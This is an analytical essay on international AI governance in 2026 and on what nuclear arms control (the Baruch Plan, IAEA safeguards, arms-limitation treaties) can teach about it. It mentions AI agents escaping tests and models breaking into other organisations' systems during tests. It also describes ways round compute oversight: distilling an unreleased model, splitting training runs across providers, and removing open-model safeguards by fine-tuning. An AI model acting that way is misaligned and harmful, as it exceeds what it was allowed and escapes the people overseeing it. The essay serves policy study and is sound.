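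InfoCom reports that all 20 members, including China and Russia, supported the principles. That count is doubtful, because the United States had announced that it would not invite South Africa's government to any G20 meeting during its G20 presidency (Martí Noticias, *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, warned in Chapel Hill about rogue models and called for close international coordination. Altman and Hassabis also said that international standards and oversight were needed, which is more than the ministers' main text provided.

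Less than three weeks later, the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany signed the Call, which proposes a new international institution. A government could oppose a new national regulator and still want a UN body to set standards. A simpler explanation is that neither text is binding, so governments can sign both. The G20 cannot compel its members, but Stan points out that governments still cite its agreed language at home, and a finance ministry that does not want to pay for an AI regulator can now cite the Carolina Principles.

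The principles go next to the G20 leaders, who meet at President Trump's resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. In late November, WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) described trade and Vladimir Putin's possible attendance as the biggest open questions. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, from the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that foreign ministers failed to agree on any common text in October and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the wars among the countries at the meeting. Another dispute over the wars could hinder a joint statement in December.

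Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to form a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will outline his ideas in Florida, according to The National. A coalition would not need the consent of every G20 member, so the United States could not block it by refusing to sign. Britain could contribute its testing institute, and if the EU joined, the group would include a regulator with a legal right to examine models.

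The plan has no published membership or rules yet, and it may run into the problem Britain had in September. If Washington again asks companies to withhold a model, a coalition of willing countries that lack the model can do little except close their markets. It is also unclear how the plan relates to the Call, which Britain did not sign, though many of the most likely members of its coalition did.

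### China's proposed organisation

Chinese officials regularly describe the UN as the main channel for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this on 28 September, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the agreement establishing it, and its headquarters will probably be there too.

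China presents the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. In Shanghai, China's planning agency also published an action plan covering computing, open ecosystems and security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. This may be more attractive than a body of inspectors to a government that put capacity-building first in Geneva. China can also offer open-weight models, which no one can later take back. The organisation's role in oversight is much less clear, and nothing suggests that it will inspect Chinese developers for other members.

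China's support for international regulation is similarly limited at the UN. Fu Cong can call for stronger rules with little risk to China as long as nobody proposes to check compliance there. Chatham House argues that Beijing cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States would probably object to that too.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. It had 24 signatories after its June summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also endorsed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. The United States and China are competing for partners mainly by offering technology and trade, and neither country's group provides much strict oversight of AI developers.

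### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

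Neither announcement defines "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an attack by criminals who use AI, or an agent that escapes from a test. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the best reason for having a channel. He says that if an American company's agent broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

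For the channel to help, the company must first notice what its agent has done and tell the American government. Officials must then decide that the case is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing has to receive the message and believe it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that both countries would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents.

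OpenAI's breach in Australia shows how much could go wrong before anyone uses a hotline, because the company itself apparently did not notice the intrusion for about eight weeks. If the portal had been Chinese and Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to an American server in the first week, the White House would have had nothing useful to tell them. A hotline carries information quickly, but the American government may not have any to share, because its companies' safety duties are still largely voluntary.

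Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are sensible subjects because neither government wants criminals to have such weapons. In a CNBC interview reported by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, he also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. So far this is only Bessent's account of a conversation, but it would be a significant commitment if the two governments put it in writing and explained what taking part means.

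Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed global AI regulation, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He seems willing to discuss particular dangers with Xi but not to accept any rule written by a wider group.

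The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of it, so it is not certain that it took place. The talks are still part of the trade negotiations, which gives them experienced negotiators and regular meetings but also exposes them to disputes over chips and minerals, and the trade truce has a deadline in January.

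Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. A modest channel between the US and China might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. It would do less for third countries, which are not part of it. If an American AI agent attacked a hospital in Nairobi, the announced agreement would not require either government to call Kenya.

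### The companies as guests

Company executives now appear at nearly all of these meetings. Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council but had no vote. Companies sat with governments in Geneva, in a forum that holds no negotiations. Companies come closer to full membership in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union helped launch in July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But the commission's priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline, and it does not supervise the companies whose executives belong to it.

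Camelli and de Mooij want companies to take part in the talks for much the same reason as Bremmer and Suleyman did, but they warn that small states could end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages give them political influence. Companies invited to the talks can also influence them without taking on any obligations. For example, Amodei can propose a reporting system in New York, and if governments adopt a weak one, he breaks no promise by following it.

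International rules usually bind companies through national law. In 2004, for example, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. It relies on national police, prosecutors and courts to enforce those laws. An agreement like the one Amodei requested, banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, would probably work similarly. Anthropic's duties would depend on the law the United States passed to carry it out, and on how hard American officials tried to enforce it.

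## How nuclear arms control worked, and where it failed

Resolution 1540 was a late addition to nuclear controls that governments had been building since the 1940s. AI executives and officials often cite this history as a model, usually meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is one of four quite different things that governments tried. In 1946 they discussed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership but could not agree. In 1957 they set up the IAEA, which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties to limit the weapons they already had. The IAEA played no part in those treaties.

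### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. A report produced that March under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, soon to head the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant, the report rejected inspection as the main method of control. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. If only the authority could run such plants, anyone else's plant would be a violation in itself. The authority also had to do its own nuclear research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise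 new threats.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea at the United Nations in June. Under his version, the authority would own or control everything from uranium mines to enrichment plants, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

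The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to abolish the weapons before setting up any authority. Both countries' positions made sense. The Americans feared the Soviet army in Europe and, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls. The Soviets did not want foreigners surveying their uranium mines while only the United States had the bomb. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's principles by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

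A compromise on the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb." The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between 1944 and 1946, and governments carried out none of them.

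### The IAEA and the bargain of 1968

President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest plan in 1953. Countries with nuclear technology would share it for peaceful purposes, and an agency would check that nobody used it for military ones. The IAEA opened in 1957 to support the sharing and do the checking. It owns no mines or reactors and relies mainly on inspection, the method that the 1946 report had rejected.

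Technical help and inspections can support each other, because the help gives a country a reason to let inspectors in. But civil nuclear technology also brings a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, provided the legal basis for most of the agency's inspections. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work. In return it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

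The bargain is unequal, and many members complain that the five have not kept their side of it. The IAEA also inspects very little in those five countries. Under "voluntary offers", each government lists facilities and the agency picks some to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and have the bomb. Still, in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, along with American alliances, which made a bomb seem less necessary to countries such as Germany and Japan.

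The IAEA is mainly responsible for two of the five functions of oversight, finding out and checking compliance. States set the main rule in the treaty, and only states, acting alone or through the Security Council, can punish a country or compel it to change.

### How safeguards work

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons runs a plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Its government declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the plant's design. Inspectors then check the building against the design, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry plutonium away.

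The plant then records what material arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the government reports the figures to the agency. Inspectors check the plant's records against the government's reports, count containers, measure some of them and send samples to a laboratory. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists ways to cheat at this stage, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

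Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not stop anyone from opening it. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing unusual, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, because nuclear work leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. The mix of isotopes (variants of the same element) in a particle can show whether somebody enriched uranium beyond the declared level. This environmental sampling became routine in the 1990s, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

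The Additional Protocol of 1997 was a response to the same failure. Under the older agreements, inspectors concentrated on material that countries had declared. A country that accepts the protocol must also report on uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The agency needs this information and access to conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. But the protocol is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can decline it.

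If something is wrong, the agency's head reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors, which can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) describes this referral as mandatory under the agency's Statute, but the Board delayed Iran's referral for more than a year.

The frequency of checks depends on how quickly a country could turn a material into bomb parts. The agency uses these estimates:

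| Material | Amount treated as enough for a bomb | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium metal enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The amounts allow for losses in manufacture, and a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* adds that the experts who proposed the agency's detection goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines, not requirements.

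### When the books do not balance

At the end of each accounting period, the plant compares the stock in its books with the stock it can measure. Suppose that it starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left, but it measures 527 kg:

(500 + 120 − 90) − 527 = 3 kg

The agency calls this difference "material unaccounted for". At a reactor, where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and anything else needs an explanation. But a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder always has some difference, because material sticks to pipes and measurements are never exact. For plants that separate plutonium, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1%, or roughly 5 kg here. The missing 3 kg is less than both that and the 8 kg the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

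So the result is not good evidence of theft, but it does not rule theft out. Someone who took 3 kg in each of three periods would have 9 kg, so inspectors add up the differences over time. Random errors should produce gains about as often as losses, so a run of losses is suspicious, although a badly calibrated scale could also cause one.

The same percentage error is a much bigger problem in a bigger plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth by the agency's measure. If inspectors relied on the annual balance alone, they might want a 95% chance of catching a theft, with false alarms in only 5% of honest years. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, a theft would have to be about 260 kg, or 3.3 times the 80 kg error, to be caught that reliably.

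Balancing the plutonium accounts every month would help, because 1% of a month's plutonium is under 7 kg. By the same calculation, inspectors could then reliably detect a single theft of about 22 kg, which is still nearly three bombs' worth. They also use cameras, seals and continuous monitoring instruments, which a thief would have to evade too. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that governments should forbid large plants of this kind unless there is highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect all significant diversions. That is closer to the position of Acheson and Lilienthal's experts, who in 1946 did not want countries to run such plants at all.

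### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq was an NPT member, and inspectors who checked its declared nuclear material about twice a year found none missing. Yet in the 1980s it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at the site they inspected. The agency learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Using American intelligence, they followed a convoy of lorries carrying enrichment equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired into the air. That September another team found documents on bomb design and spent four days in a Baghdad car park because Iraq would not let them leave with the papers.

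The inspectors went on to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revival. The United States still invaded, and its own later search found that Iraq had not restarted the programme. Inspectors had missed a great deal under the ordinary rules, but with wide powers and good intelligence they assessed Iraq more accurately than the governments that went to war.

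South Africa built six bombs while it was outside the NPT, so it broke no promise to the IAEA. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. South Africa abandoned the site under Western pressure but went on building weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he took office in 1989. Staff took the bombs apart, and the country joined the treaty in 1991, though de Klerk did not tell the public about the weapons until 1993. Inspectors then worked through years of records from the enrichment plant to see whether the uranium it had produced matched the uranium on hand. Their work was much easier because the government wanted to be believed. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any uranium back.

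In North Korea the agency did catch a false declaration. The government reported in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon complex, and the mix of isotopes suggested it had done so several times over a few years. American satellite pictures also showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the agency demanded to see them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board then reported the country to the Security Council.

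North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then removed the agency's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The IAEA's Board again referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The sanctions that followed have not made it disarm.

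### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and IAEA inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. Under a 2015 deal, the Council suspended the sanctions and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. The Council's sanctions returned in 2025.

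The agency had found traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* dates that investigation to 2018. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran* (Murphy, 2026) recounts that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and that the United States soon joined. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. In September 2025, the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. A second war began in February 2026.

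Before the first strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. By the agency's report of 13 November 2026, they could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Most of this uranium is enriched to 60%. If all of it were, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, and *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that they still cannot confirm exactly where it is.

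This does not prove that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons programme. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote only that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The bombing damaged plants that Iran could have used to enrich the uranium further, but it also ended the inspections that tracked the material. Iran's government now argues that it need not give inspectors normal access to sites that others have attacked and may attack again. That argument conflicts with Iran's safeguards agreement, which Iran has no right to suspend, though its reluctance to publish the location of its uranium is understandable.

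On 9 September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries can veto any punishment. Baruch had tried to remove this veto. When Grossi addressed the Council in October, he could only urge Iran to grant access, which he called its legal obligation (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

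Iran still allows some inspections at its Bushehr power station. But on 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it first condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan reports that members of parliament have registered a bill to leave the NPT. If the bill led to withdrawal, Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea.

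### The treaties that limited arsenals

The NPT did not limit the number of American or Soviet weapons. The two governments negotiated those limits between themselves, starting with the SALT agreements of 1972. At first, each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole category of missiles, therefore allowed inspectors from each country to visit the other's bases. START I followed in 1991 with deep cuts in long-range weapons.

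New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine but promised to respect the limits.

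The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump never formally accepted. American officials argued that the treaty left out Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 (Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*), and China sees no reason to accept limits while it is so far behind.

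Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, was not quite right to declare that Russia and the United States had no treaty limiting strategic nuclear forces for the first time since 1972 (Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026)), because the SALT limits on offensive missiles formally lapsed in 1977 and a successor signed in 1979 never took legal effect. Both governments still mostly kept to the limits until 1986, and they could do so again. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but that period ended in August and neither government appears to have announced a replacement.

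The United States and Russia can each exceed the old limits without building new missiles, by loading spare warheads onto missiles they already have. In NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026), the researcher Mackenzie Knight-Boyle warns that each may add hundreds of warheads out of fear that the other is doing so. Satellites will not show whether either country has added warheads, because they would be inside the missiles.

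Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of early December, no treaty limits how many nuclear weapons the United States or Russia may deploy.

### How governments controlled private companies

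Private companies build reactors, enrich uranium and run power stations, but they are not parties to any of these treaties. A company needs a licence from its own government. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licence and can inspect the company, fine it or shut its plant. In a country without nuclear weapons, the safeguards agreement covers all peaceful nuclear material under the state's jurisdiction, whoever owns it, so the company takes the measurements and the government answers for them to the IAEA. Inspectors may spend weeks inside a private plant, but if the figures are wrong, the Board censures the country, and the national authorities decide whether to punish the company.

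Governments also license exports. The main supplier countries agree on lists of sensitive equipment, and each is supposed to stop its companies from selling these items to a buyer without safeguards. This depends on every government watching its companies closely, and several did not. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch contractor to the enrichment company Urenco, took home centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build its bomb. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers in several countries. Western companies had also sold Iraq much of the equipment for its secret programme.

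A government that has agreed to inspections can make a company accept them, even from a rival country. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in 1988 to watch the gate of a rocket-motor factory owned by Hercules, an American company, while American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk.

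## What nuclear arms control can and cannot teach about AI

The Soviet inspectors in Utah could watch what left the rocket factory, but they could not tell its owner how to run it. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, signed by founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that the most powerful AI would eventually need an authority with much broader powers, "something like an IAEA". This authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Each country would still decide what an AI may say.

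The IAEA can inspect a reactor but cannot order anyone to shut it down. The founders used its name for a proposed body that could also compel changes. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again asked for "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July, his *Financial Times* article cited the IAEA as one of three models, alongside aviation safety rules and financial standards, as SiliconANGLE reports. The forum he proposed in that article gave nobody a clear right to inspect a data centre.

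Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, predicted in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that a pause, a ban or a global governing body for AI would fail. Similar nuclear proposals had failed, they argued, because great powers do not give up a technology that a rival might use against them. They were more impressed by the interests that the United States and the Soviet Union found they shared, such as each wanting the other to keep its bombs safe from thieves.

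Their requests were fairly modest. They wanted each company that trains advanced models to set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work. They asked the US government to appoint a nonpartisan commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a model's release. They also proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi meet privately to explain how each assessed the dangers and kept his own country's companies from exporting them, with scientists from both countries to advise them. An agency comparable to the IAEA would come later. The US–China dialogue of September 2026 looks like a late start on this plan, but the American safeguards are still largely voluntary.

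In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful in several ways even if the two technologies are not much alike. It provides concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rivals might not rush to build superintelligence if each could sabotage the other's data centres. It also provides warnings. For example, because Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, one author doubts that an AI laboratory could keep a lead long enough to leave its safety work until the end. The comparison also makes bold proposals for AI easier to raise, because governments once seriously discussed an equally bold one, international ownership of all dangerous nuclear work.

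This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify copying nuclear institutions, and Hatz does not claim otherwise. Her selection also favoured works that found lessons, because she excluded articles that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or recommending anything. The warning that an agency like the IAEA would not work for AI is mostly useful to people who were planning to create one.

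### The argument for an IAEA for AI

The people who do want to build one rely on roughly these premises:

1. Frontier AI is dangerous, and the governments that matter recognise the danger.
2. Building it takes a scarce physical input that someone can count.
3. Inspectors can detect cheating in time for others to respond.
4. States can make the companies obey.
5. Access to the technology is a good enough reward for accepting inspections.
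6. Someone can punish a country that breaks the rules.

The argument still holds if some of them are only partly true. The real IAEA has been useful for decades even though punishment has often been weak or late.

### Do governments agree on the danger?

Two arms-control researchers, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, objected early on that AI had no equivalent of Hiroshima. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), they wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one was distracting governments from harm AI was already doing. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* quotes Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, as saying that discussions of such a treaty might be "ahead of their time". But she also described the obvious reply that, if treaties usually follow catastrophes, it would be better to agree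 on one before a catastrophe happens.

Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield makes the most detailed case for an agency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield argues that leading governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will show how serious the threat is.

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and leaders from 20 countries asked the UN to consider a new institution. But no AI system has caused mass deaths, and the United States opposes a global regulator.

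Agreement on the danger might not be enough. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 even though everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. One study that Hatz reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The closest equivalent today may be a shared American and Chinese wish to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. That could support a narrow agreement, but probably not an agency with the powers OpenAI's founders had in mind.

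### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips. Belfield compares training to enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments might control. Chips may even be easier to control. Each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the production of AI chips have one to three. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced AI chips could start with reports from six companies. It would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips and would exclude those in household appliances.

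The United States already takes advantage of this concentration. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It widened the rules a year later and has revised them several times since. The controls depend on help from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Like the nuclear bargain, they deny countries a technology, but unlike it, they give China no way to earn access by accepting inspections. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would add a route to access by letting countries import the best chips if an international agency found that they regulated frontier AI properly.

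The AI Frontiers guest essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the strongest case against the comparison. It argues that governments cannot withhold any AI input the way they can withhold plutonium, because Chinese companies may learn to make advanced chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Experts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one assessment that puts China generations behind in key areas and another that finds some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. Very strict controls may also give China more reason to build its own chip industry.

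The effect of better algorithms is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. To finish in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the developer needs:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

Suppose also that efficiency triples every year, so that the same capability takes a third as many operations as it did the year before. The real rate is uncertain, but at this one the numbers fall quickly:

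| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

An inspector who watched only clusters of 30,000 chips or more would miss this model after a year. After three years, it would also fall below the EU's threshold. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has been much more stable because physics constrains it. If that amount shrank at the same rate, the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb would fall to about 0.9 kg within two years, and the agency would have to keep redesigning its inspections.

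The newest models would still be easy to find. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years. At that rate, the leading developer would need more than 500,000 of these chips after two years, while someone reproducing the older model would need 3,600.

The value of counting chips depends on what governments fear. If they fear that a rival will take the lead, they have to watch the largest clusters, which are hard to hide. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus is just as dangerous two years later, when thousands of organisations may be able to afford the chips to train it.

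### Copying, distillation and smuggling

Counting chips helps control the making of AI models but does much less to control their spread. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a bomb or enriched uranium, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told CyberScoop that it takes only one person to leak a model. Some developers publish the weights deliberately. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), many models just one generation behind the best are free to download, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on new data.

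Developers can also evade a limit on training without stealing anything. Ansari describes how a company could train a "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never release it, and distill it into a smaller model below the threshold. Another company could divide a training run among several cloud providers. BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, could in theory have appeared in the providers' records as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can scale up as quickly as frontier training.

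Evidence on chip smuggling is mixed. In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found relatively little of it. A year later, the AI Frontiers critique cited reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Ansari describes re-export through third countries as a documented way around the controls and says customs data can help reveal these routes.

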